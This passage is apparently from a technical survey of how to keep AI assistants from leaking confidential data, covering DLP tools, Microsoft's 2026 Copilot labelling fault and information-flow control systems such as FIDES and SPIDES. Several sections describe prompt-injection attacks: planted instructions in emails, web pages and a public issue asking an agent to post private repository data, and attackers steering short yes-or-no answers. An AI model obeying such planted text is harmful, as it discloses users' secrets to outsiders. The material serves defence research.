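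The next year's contest was harder. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) used models to merge two to four papers into a new one, and the competing programs had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. A keyword method, which ranks articles by the unusual words they share with the new paper, put 58% of the true sources in its top ten. Embeddings alone found 45%. The winning entry combined the two, searched one sentence at a time and found 85%. The keyword method did surprisingly well, probably because technical terms in physics and computer science often survive heavy rewording, and a long paper contains many of them. The organisers had also picked papers that kept some trace of their sources. By contrast, the reply to the Leeds supplier is 107 characters long, and its only distinctive word is "Leeds", which presumably appears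 in much of the company's mail.

Removing sensitive phrases before a message goes out has a similar weakness. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) deleted a list of forbidden phrases from work messages, then had models write to an audience that was not supposed to learn the underlying facts. None of the 288 outputs from either of the two main models contained a forbidden phrase. Two outside annotators examined 130 outputs and agreed that 10 (7.7%) still disclosed the protected information, by paraphrase or by naming the general category. They disagreed about another 27, so the true rate could be much higher.

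In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026), a small model rewrote an email about a student's health and removed some of the explicit wording, but the new version still mentioned respiratory care, environmental triggers and clearance for activities. According to a model acting as judge, a reader could reconstruct two of the three private facts. Adding a final checker produced a vaguer email, which confirmed that the student could take part in normal school activities and passed the test.

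### Trained classifiers

A classifier needs no stored copy of the secret. Developers train it on examples of confidential and harmless documents, so it may recognise a confidential document that nobody has fingerprinted. Shapira and colleagues note that this takes many training documents and produces many false alarms. It also works badly when a long harmless document contains one secret paragraph, because most of the text looks harmless.

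Newer classifiers are language models that follow a written policy instead of learning from thousands of examples. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) puts one in front of a coding assistant. The classifier receives each prompt that a programmer is about to send, along with a 106-line policy in plain language, and returns "allow", "block" or "review". If it doesn't answer in time, the software blocks the prompt. On 927 test prompts, it stopped 96.5% of the sensitive ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction instead of the full policy, the same model stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did worse than the first model under the full policy, stopping 64.1% of the sensitive prompts and 14.7% of the harmless ones.

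Park and colleagues built the test prompts themselves, many from templates, so results on a company's real traffic might be quite different. Some of the confidential business prompts contained a phrase marking them as restricted, which makes them easier to spot than unmarked secrets.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that checks prompts with both pattern matching and a trained detector before sending them to an outside model. The company says this reduces exposure but does not promise to catch every sensitive value. It also notes that masking can remove information the model needs, such as a date of birth when the model has to apply an age limit.

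### Markers, file labels and destinations

A planted marker, often called a canary, is a unique string placed in a confidential file. The DLP software searches outgoing text for it. A random string of sixteen letters almost never turns up by chance, so a match nearly always means that the text came from that file. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding markers inside ordinary-looking content. Canaries work well when someone copies a whole file, but much less well when a model reads the file and writes something new, because a meaningless string is unlikely to appear in the new text.

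A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", marks a file regardless of its wording. An employee or a program applies the label, which stays attached when someone compresses or moves the file. A rule can then stop the file from leaving without examining its contents, or act earlier by keeping an AI assistant from opening it. The rule protects only the labelled file, so a new email describing the file's contents has no label unless software adds one.

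Organisations usually combine destination rules with another check. Microsoft's instructions for fingerprints include a sample rule that warns the sender when a message matches a confidential form and a recipient is outside the organisation. A company can also exempt certain senders, for example to let its legal department send patent applications to other firms. Microsoft now applies similar rules to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. According to a notice from Microsoft, an organisation can stop Copilot from processing prompts that contain sensitive information, from using them in outside web searches, and from drawing on files with certain labels. The organisation can also exclude emails from outside, which works rather like a crude integrity label.

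### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In January and February 2026, Copilot summarised emails that it should have left alone. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains what the rule was meant to do. The writer labelled an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about the project. With the rule working, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. (That answer confirms that the email exists, though here only to the person who wrote it.)

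The rule did not work for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders because of what Microsoft called a "code issue". Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued alert CW1226324 on 3 February. The Stack reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but the fix was still rolling out to some customers more than two weeks later. The alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and attracted little notice until the press reported it.

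The emails carried the right labels and the organisations had written the right rule, but the software failed to enforce it in two folders. One was Sent Items, a very obvious folder to test. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, also calls the fault a failure of policy enforcement. A better classifier would have made no difference, because no message had been disguised or misread. Any defence based on labels, including more advanced ones, can fail in the same way if a single route through the software skips the check.

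Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot summarised emails from the user's own Drafts and Sent Items and showed the summaries to that user. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the alert, said that the contents stayed with the people who had written the emails and that no patient information was exposed, TahawulTech reports. If these accounts are right, the fault let Copilot process emails it was not supposed to process, but revealed no secrets to anyone new. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's earlier questions about whether data had crossed boundaries within organisations, and its later statement is the main evidence that none did.

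### Data lineage

Some newer DLP products record a file's history, which their makers call data lineage. Software on each computer logs when someone opens, copies, renames, edits or uploads a file, and when they paste text from one document into another. It joins these events into a chain. Suppose a director pastes a paragraph of the closure memo into a blank document, rewrites every sentence, saves it as "notes" and attaches it to a private email. The text no longer resembles the memo and the new file has no label, but the history leads back to the memo, so a rule can block the upload. Data lineage can therefore catch sensitive text that a person has reworded by hand.

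An assistant interrupts the chain when it summarises the memo, because it writes new text instead of pasting the original. The software can log that the memo went in and that new text came out, but it has to determine whether the two are connected. It could treat everything the assistant writes afterwards as derived from the memo, in effect carrying a label through the model. It could compare the texts, which brings back the problem of rewording. Or it could start a fresh history for the summary and lose the connection. If the assistant runs on a remote service and fetches the memo from there, software on the manager's laptop may record only that she typed a request and received a reply.

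Summaries do not reliably preserve written restrictions either. Wang and colleagues gave models work conversations in which sensitive facts came with instructions such as "for the scheduler only", and asked for summaries that another agent would use. With a limit of 25 words, three models left out 25% to 39% of the restrictions entirely but kept every fact needed for the task. When a sensitive fact arrived without its restriction, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, passed it on to the wrong audience in all 48 trials, compared with 2 of 48 when a clear restriction came with it.

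The same experiment tested attaching a separate list of permitted audiences to each fact. When the lists were correct, the two main models disclosed nothing in 48 trials each, and a third model disclosed something in 4. When 30% of the audience labels were wrong, the two main models leaked in 11 and 15 trials. The conversations were invented and the restrictions were written in prose, so the results are only indirect evidence about lineage products, which keep their records outside the text. But the results suggest that a restriction should be passed along separately from the summary.

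It is also unclear how much sensitive data reaches AI tools. A widely repeated figure, that 34.8% of the data employees submit to these tools is sensitive, comes from Cyberhaven, which sells data lineage software. The figure is weak evidence because the company counted what its own product had recorded and classified, and it benefits from a high number.

### Each method on the Leeds reply

The table applies each method to the assistant's email turning down a quote for Leeds. It assumes the memo has been labelled, fingerprinted and planted with a marker, which is more preparation than many companies would do.

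| Method | What it examines | Likely result for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern with a check digit | Text | Sent, because it contains no digits |
| Exact record matching | Text, compared with stored records | Sent, because there is no identifying number to look up |
| Document fingerprint | Text, compared with the memo | Sent, because it is too short and words things differently |
| Trained classifier | Text | Probably sent, unless the policy covers the future of individual sites |
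| Planted marker | Text, for a sign of its origin | Sent, because the assistant did not copy the marker |
| File label checked at the exit | Origin | Sent, because the email is a new item without a label |
| File label checked before reading | Origin | Never written, because the assistant cannot open the memo |
| Destination rule | Destination | Sent if the supplier is an approved contact, otherwise stopped with every other email to them |
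| Data lineage | Origin | Stopped only if the product links the email to the memo |

The classifier is the only text-based method with much chance of catching the reply. If its policy were to flag any statement about whether a plant will need services next year, a good model would probably stop the reply. It would also stop many ordinary emails to contractors. A narrower policy that mentioned Leeds would raise fewer false alarms, but it would reveal the closure to everyone who maintains the policy file.

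Keeping the assistant away from the memo works best in this case. Without it, the assistant would have no reason to treat next year's plans as unusual and would ask for all three quotes. But she could not use the assistant for anything involving the memo, including a first draft of the announcement to the staff in Leeds.

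## Labels that follow data through an agent

A manager who wants her assistant to help write the closure announcement has to let it read the memo, but whatever it writes next has no label. With information-flow control (IFC), software labels everything the assistant writes according to what it had read by then, and checks the label before anything leaves. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to do this for AI agents in a system called FIDES, and the company has since built versions of it into its tools.

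### The tracked loop

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels every item in the conversation. Each item has an integrity label, which in the simplest version is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. The conversation as a whole also has a running label. It normally starts as trusted and readable by anyone, based on the developer's instructions and the user's request.

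When a tool returns data, code wrapped around the tool labels the result, either as a whole or field by field. With field-by-field labels, an email's sending address can count as trusted, because mail servers can authenticate it, while the body does not. The software joins these labels into the running label and sends the conversation to the model. Whatever the model returns gets the full running label.

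When the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool only if the labels on the call and on each argument satisfy the policy for that tool. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool saves gets the same label. If the assistant saves a note about the closure today, the note will still have a restricted list of readers next month, provided the storage keeps the labels.

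In the Leeds example, the labels change like this:

| Step | Label on the new item | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for replies to her supplier emails | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The assistant opens the supplier's message | Untrusted; manager and supplier | Untrusted; manager and supplier |
| The assistant opens the memo | Trusted; manager and four directors | Untrusted; manager only |
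| The model asks to send the reply | Untrusted; manager only | Unchanged |

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a tool that does something consequential, such as paying a bill, may run only if the call and its arguments are all trusted. Under the permitted-readers policy, a tool may send data to a group of recipients R only if all of them are among the readers S on the data's label:

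$$R \subseteq S$$

The reply to the supplier fails both policies. It fails the permitted-readers policy because R is the supplier and S contains only the manager. It fails the trusted-action policy because the supplier's text, which could have contained anything, was in the conversation when the model decided to send the email. The permitted-readers policy limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, but it doesn't stop hidden instructions from steering the agent. The trusted-action policy stops the steering but doesn't restrict who receives the data.

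A company can require a tool to satisfy both policies, at least one of them, or a specific one. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required both only for adding people to a calendar event. Payments, bookings, deletions and password changes had to satisfy a form of the trusted-action policy. Emails and chat messages could go out if they satisfied either policy. Accepting either policy is a form of robust declassification. Declassification is a deliberate decision to relax a confidentiality label, and it is robust if an attacker cannot trigger it. The reasoning is that if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send something, the release "can be assumed to be intentional".

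That assumption is weak when the danger is a mistake. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to write to the supplier and say which sites to quote for. The assistant reads the memo, which is trusted, and sends the same three sentences as before. No outsider influenced it, so the either-policy rule allows the email. The manager meant to send an email but not to disclose the closure. To catch this mistake, the company would have to apply the permitted-readers policy to every outgoing email, even when the conversation is trusted.

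### Hiding data from the model

Simple tracking prevents an agent from doing many jobs, because one email from a stranger in the conversation rules out every later trusted action. FIDES is therefore designed to keep restricted data out of the conversation. Before adding a tool result, it checks each field. If a field's label is stricter than the running label, FIDES stores the contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents, with their labels, when the tool runs.

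This is enough for some tasks, such as forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague. The model calls the email reader, gets back a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and passes it to the messaging tool. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text, although the body of the message is untrusted. A policy can require the tool and recipient to be chosen this way while allowing an untrusted body.

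To summarise the emails, FIDES sends them, along with a question, to a separate model that has no tools. Instructions hidden in an email might make this model write a false or empty summary, but they can't make it call a tool. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the labels of everything the model read. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. Another system, CaMeL, builds on similar ideas. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes it as separating planning from data processing.

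Tasks are harder when the next step depends on what the data contains, as in "if one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the main model has to learn something about the emails. FIDES lets it open a variable, but this adds the labels of the contents to the running label. To limit this effect, the main model can ask the separate model a yes-or-no question and open only the answer. If the answer is yes, a further query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can allow a yes or no drawn from untrusted text but block a paragraph.

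Even a yes-or-no answer can trigger a consequential action. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The separate model answers "true" and the agent books. Someone who could plant text in the reviews would need to change only that answer to control whether the agent books. Zhou and Zhang raise a similar objection, using the question of whether a draft has approval for release outside the company. Restricting the source to yes or no limits how it can respond, but does not give it the authority to approve anything. The label also doesn't record how many questions the agent has asked. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so an agent that asked twenty such questions about one email would give the email's writer up to 20 bits of influence.

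Hiding the supplier's message in a variable would also let the Leeds reply go out under the either-policy rule that Costa and colleagues used for email. The running label stays trusted while the assistant deals with the request, and that rule's version of the trusted-action policy ignores the labels on the arguments. The simple loop would have blocked the reply because the assistant could see the supplier's untrusted message. Hiding the message stops the supplier from steering the assistant, but it also removes the only thing that would have made this rule block an honest mistake.

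### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work in four simulated settings: a workspace with email and a calendar, travel booking, a bank, and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. Their attack, which assumes knowledge of the agent's tools, was the most effective against GPT-4o on the benchmark's leaderboard.

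With GPT-4o, an undefended basic agent, which shows the model every tool result, carried out 152 real injections. The number fell to 20 when the model first discarded the tools it wouldn't need. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, FIDES allowed none, and neither did the basic agent once Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to it. The checks alone therefore stop the attacks, and the main benefit of hiding tool results in variables is that the agent can finish more tasks with the checks on.

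AgentDojo's own scoring counted slightly more successful attacks, 160 against the undefended agent and 3 against FIDES with checks. The researchers reviewed these by hand and discounted three kinds. In some, the software had blocked the tool call but the benchmark had counted the attempt. In others, the policy allowed the action because it disclosed nothing, such as creating a calendar entry with no participants. The rest changed only what the agent told its user, for example by adding a glowing recommendation of a place to visit. Such changes affect the user but break neither policy.

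The zero also depends on how the researchers assigned labels. AgentDojo has none, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it, which guaranteed that the labels were correct for these attacks. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right. In one banking task, for example, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. It never opened the untrusted subject line, so the policy allowed the change. At a real bank, the sender of a payment chooses its amount as well as its subject, and so could influence the agent's decision through the amount.

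The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The figures for each setting come from Costa and colleagues and are averages over five runs. The last column is a plain average of the four settings.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
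| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

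The o1 agent's score fell about 23 percentage points with protection, from 84% for the undefended basic agent to 61% for FIDES with checks. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the points lost to simple tracking, 8 with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. OpenAI built o1 for step-by-step reasoning, and it used the variables more reliably than GPT-4o, which sometimes confused their names. Scores fell most in Banking and Slack because over 40% of their tasks depend on what the data contains. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Simple tracking lowered the Travel score only slightly because many Travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no secret leaks.

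Both models date from 2024, so an undefended agent today would probably carry out far fewer than 152 injections. The count of zero with FIDES does not depend on how well the model resists them.

The test provides much weaker evidence about keeping secrets. The software created variables only for untrusted data, so the model could read confidential data directly. To protect secrets, the researchers relied on the recipient check and on blocking messages that contained untrusted links. The benchmark also recorded a failure only when an attacker's goal was achieved, so an honest reply that told a supplier too much would not have counted.

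### Why the wording makes no difference

The joining rule and the code around the tools determine the labels, and neither the model nor an attacker's text can change them. The assistant could describe the closure in Welsh or in any of the $2^{128}$ acceptable wordings from the earlier example, and the label would be the same. A stronger model doesn't weaken the check, as long as every exit goes through it.

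The guarantee is explicit secrecy, so it doesn't cover timing or what an outsider can infer from the agent's decisions. It also doesn't cover text the agent shows its own user, which Costa and colleagues treat as harmless by default. That can be a mistake when the text contains a link or an image, because displaying it may send a request to an outside server. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that the same checks apply to them.

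Wrong labels are probably a larger practical problem. Costa and colleagues take an email's readers to be its sender and recipients. If someone has shared the email more widely, this label is stricter than necessary, which is the safer kind of error. They also mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted once a prompt-injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Zhou and Zhang point to tools whose behaviour changes. If a document converter starts forwarding its input to an outside service, it discloses data that the policy does not account for, even though the tool's name and arguments have not changed.

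### Public and private repositories

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service it owns, on experimental support for FIDES in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, which so far covers only some of GitHub's tools.

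The main example for the coding assistant comes from an attack researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A developer's assistant can read her company's private code repositories and a public one where anyone can report a problem. An attacker files a report there, asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. If the assistant obeys, the private data appears on a public page.

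GitHub's tools now have an optional feature that labels files and reports from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. Once an assistant has read both kinds, its running label becomes untrusted and private, and a policy forbids it from posting publicly. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can keep working unattended.

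The labels travel through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP messages have a field for extra data, where a tool can put labels, and software that doesn't support them can ignore the field. A tool's provider can publish a policy in the same way. Microsoft gives an example for posting to a Teams chat channel, which compares the channel's members with the message's permitted readers. If any members aren't permitted readers, it prompts the user for a decision and names the people who would gain access, which is far more useful than a generic "Allow this action?" prompt. But the policy skips the comparison whenever the conversation is trusted, so, like the either-policy rule, it doesn't catch honest mistakes in that case.

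Most existing tools provide no labels, so Microsoft has published a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and adds labels to the tools' output. Someone still has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and choose a policy. A cruder method uses hints already published with the tools about what they do. For example, a tool that only reads from a closed system can always run. A tool that reads from the outside world, such as a web search, can run if everything in the query is public. A destructive tool can wait for a person's approval.

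*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler gateway, SAMOS, which labels tools instead of data. SAMOS rates the confidentiality of what each tool reads and writes as high or low, and tracks the level of the session. In the repository case, reading the public report marks the session as low, and the gateway then refuses to open the private repository. Microsoft's policy would let the agent read the private repository but block the posting. SAMOS needs less labelling, but it would hinder a developer who reads a public bug report and wants the assistant to fix private code. The same tool may also read both kinds of repository, so no single rating fits it. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of each result, which amounts to labelling data again. The thesis tests SAMOS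 only on the repository case and gives no completion rates.

Agent Framework's labels are also coarse. Microsoft's documentation lists three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. Each tool that sends data can have a maximum level, which applies whether or not the conversation is trusted, so it covers honest mistakes too. But the levels don't specify who may read the data. An email tool with a maximum of "public" could not send the Leeds memo even to the four directors, while one with a maximum of "private" could send it to the supplier.

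A developer may also forget to label a tool. According to the May announcement, the software treated such a tool's output as trusted and public. The documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, which it describes as failing closed. That is true for prompt injection, because unlabelled text cannot trigger a protected action, but the default fails open for secrets. If nobody labelled the tool that searches the manager's files, the memo would count as public, and an email tool limited to public data could send the memo's contents to the supplier.

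### Labels on web pages

Data is harder to label when an agent uses a web browser. An email tool returns a message with a known sender and recipients, but a shop's page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card number. The effects of browser actions are also hard to predict, since a click might follow a link or delete an account. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends IFC to browser agents by having website operators label the parts of their pages.

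The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts. On those sites, the operator marks each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and lists which sites may receive it. The software treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. On the shop's page, the agent at first sees the price and two variable names, one standing for the review and one for the card number. If it opens the card number, the running label's list of permitted recipients shrinks to the user and the shop, while the review stays hidden. SPIDES therefore hides both confidential and untrusted data, which the AgentDojo test of FIDES did not do.

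Reading is always allowed. Clicking something on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, requires a trusted conversation and trusted arguments. Typing into a form is allowed if it satisfies either the trusted-action or the permitted-readers policy, but here the trusted-action policy also depends on the labels on the text being typed. This prevents the failure in which the Leeds reply passed the check because the supplier's message was in a variable. Running arbitrary code is always forbidden, but the user can approve other actions that fail a check.

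Zverev and colleagues built a test environment of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, some aimed at stealing private data. They assumed that once a model reads any untrusted content, the attacker chooses the model's output, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance. With five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5.5, no attack succeeded against SPIDES. It completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, averaging 1.84 human approvals per completed task. The researchers made the generous assumption that the user always tells safe requests from unsafe ones.

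UCM, a rival defence, was nearly as secure but let through between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks. It hides untrusted text from the main model and lets a separate model pass back short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, without tracking them afterwards. An attacker could change the answer by planting false data instead of instructions. This is good evidence that the worry about yes-or-no answers applies in practice.

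SPIDES depends on website operators to do the labelling. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to writing the descriptions that sites already provide for screen readers, and argue that it would not be much of a burden for most operators. An unlabelled part of a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so an operator who overlooks the card number exposes it. Apart from the user, the permitted readers are websites, not people. If the manager's email runs in a browser, messages to a director and to the supplier both go to the same mail site, so the permitted-readers policy treats them the same.

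### Telling the agent about the rules

FIDES does not show the model its policies, so the model may open an untrusted email it does not need and then be unable to send anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the model each tool's requirements and the running label. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it will probably make next. The checks are the same as in FIDES, so a bad plan takes more time and approvals but does not weaken security.

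On AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for anything. FIDES completed 50.1% this way, a basic agent with labels and checks 35.5%, and an agent that asked before every consequential action 24.3%. With o4-mini, a later model, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals across all completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8).

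Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a protected tool. The user can approve ten calls, or read the email once and declare it trusted. The second option is much quicker, but if she overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent can follow it with no further checks on trust. Kolluri and colleagues also considered letting the user clear a confidential document for release. They decided against it because whether someone may receive private information depends too much on the situation, and they kept approval for each call.

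## The cost of cautious labels and the need to release data

When an agent reads confidential data, its running label becomes stricter, and under the basic joining rule it never loosens. Restrictive labels can then spread from one piece of data to the next until the software blocks most useful actions. Researchers call this problem label creep. To keep its assistant useful, a company has to release some data deliberately, and a person or a program has to decide when.

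### One confidential read

Suppose a company applies the permitted-readers policy to every email, and one morning the manager gives her assistant five jobs in the same conversation.

| Job | Permitted readers of whatever the assistant writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm Thursday's lunch order with the caterer | Anyone | Sent |
| Open the closure memo and draft the staff announcement | Manager and four directors | Draft saved |
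| Email the draft to one of the directors | Manager and four directors | Sent |
| Ask the printer firm to send an engineer | Manager and four directors | Blocked |
| Send parking directions to a new starter in Hull | Manager and four directors | Blocked |

The last two emails have nothing to do with the closure. The software blocks them because the memo was in the conversation when the assistant wrote them, and it cannot detect that the memo didn't affect them. If the manager had asked for the announcement last, every email would have gone out. She could also start a new conversation after the draft, which resets the running label. But if the assistant then opened its own saved note about the announcement, the restriction would return.

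### Splitting the work between agents

A company could also divide the work among several agents, each with its own conversation, so that one agent reads the memo and another writes to the printer firm. Gregory and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a simulator with no language model. Each task is a random graph of up to 20 tool calls, in which some calls need the results of others. The simulator distributes the calls among 5 to 20 agents, marks some calls as sensitive, and runs the task in many different orders. An agent becomes sensitive when it makes a sensitive call or receives data from a sensitive agent, and it stays sensitive. They measured lost utility as the share of calls that either bring in sensitive data or come from an already sensitive agent.

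The simulated layouts were a mesh (where every agent can message every other), a star around a coordinator, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. When two agents have no direct link, their messages pass through other agents, and those agents pick up the label. Denser networks, which have a larger fraction of the possible direct links, nearly always lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and lost utility was −0.96.

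That correlation describes only the ranking of nine layouts, and the differences between them were small. With five agents and 4 of 20 calls sensitive, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal network with a direct link wherever the task needed one. The hierarchy lost about 4 points more and the ring about 3. Adding agents reduced the loss, but it also adds links to monitor. A mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout.

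Even the ideal network lost utility, because a call that uses the result of a sensitive call has to carry the sensitive call's label, whichever agent makes it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot remove the loss.

The simulation can rank designs, but it can't show how many real tasks a company would lose. It counts every sensitive call as lost, whereas a real policy would allow some of them, such as emailing the draft to a director. It also treats tasks as random graphs, which real tasks are not. A real agent might put off opening the memo until the end, or open it for no good reason at the start.

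Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the loss with a working agent. In their system, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and software then follows the labels through the plan. On AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of plans, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. They added little security in this test because the model planned before reading anything an attacker could write. Only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks, and the checks stopped those four. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields and treating data as trusted after an explicit check.

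### Declassification

Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification. The counterpart for integrity labels, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as endorsement, lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes a system for running agents with limited powers, repeats a standard way of describing a release policy by what information it covers, who may release it, where in the system the release happens, and when. In the Leeds case, the company might let the manager (who) release the date of the staff meeting (what) through the calendar tool (where) on the morning of the announcement (when).

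Declassification, which means removing a label so that data can be released, is the weak point of a labelled system. The decision usually depends on what the text means or whether someone has agreed to share it, and a person or a model can misjudge either. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead whoever has the power to remove a label, even though no choice of words can change the label itself.

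### Fixed rules and limited answers

Ordinary code is the most predictable way to decide on a release. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose something to release, such as a file path, a time interval or an approval number, but the proposal stays untrusted until trusted code has checked it. The code then issues a release for one destination field. A free-text explanation never qualifies. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a language model can point to evidence that the system's fixed release rule needs, but cannot authorise a release by itself. In *Agent libOS*, a classifier can veto an action or refer it for review, but cannot approve one. Fooling the model is therefore not enough to get data out of these systems.

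Rules for releasing data are hard to write because someone has to foresee which releases are safe. A rule that lets the assistant name sites in emails to approved suppliers would usually be harmless, but in the Leeds case it would release the secret.

Limiting the form of the answer doesn't solve this. A form with one tick-box for each of the three plants can carry at most 3 bits, but an empty box for Leeds still discloses the closure. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) write in *APPA* that checking an answer's form "declassifies nothing", because even a choice from a short list can carry information. In their system, the company has to decide separately who may read the answer.

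### Human approval

A person may know things that no rule contains, such as the fact that the supplier's engineers chat with the staff at Leeds. But the person also needs to know where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

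Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of events approved 32.5%. Those who saw a display that traced the data's history and summarized the consequence in one statement approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from showing people the details, instructions and log. The advantage of the display over the plain log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

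The better displays had drawbacks. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the traced history and 16 with the ordinary prompt, and volunteers approved slightly fewer harmless requests (85.8% against 91.7%). The display also depends on software finding the history. In a separate test, the monitor behind it detected 89.2% of the violations.

Those volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, but someone working with a coding agent may face hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission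 prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and a leak in a polite email would probably be harder to spot.

Evidence from everyday use also supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than growing trust.

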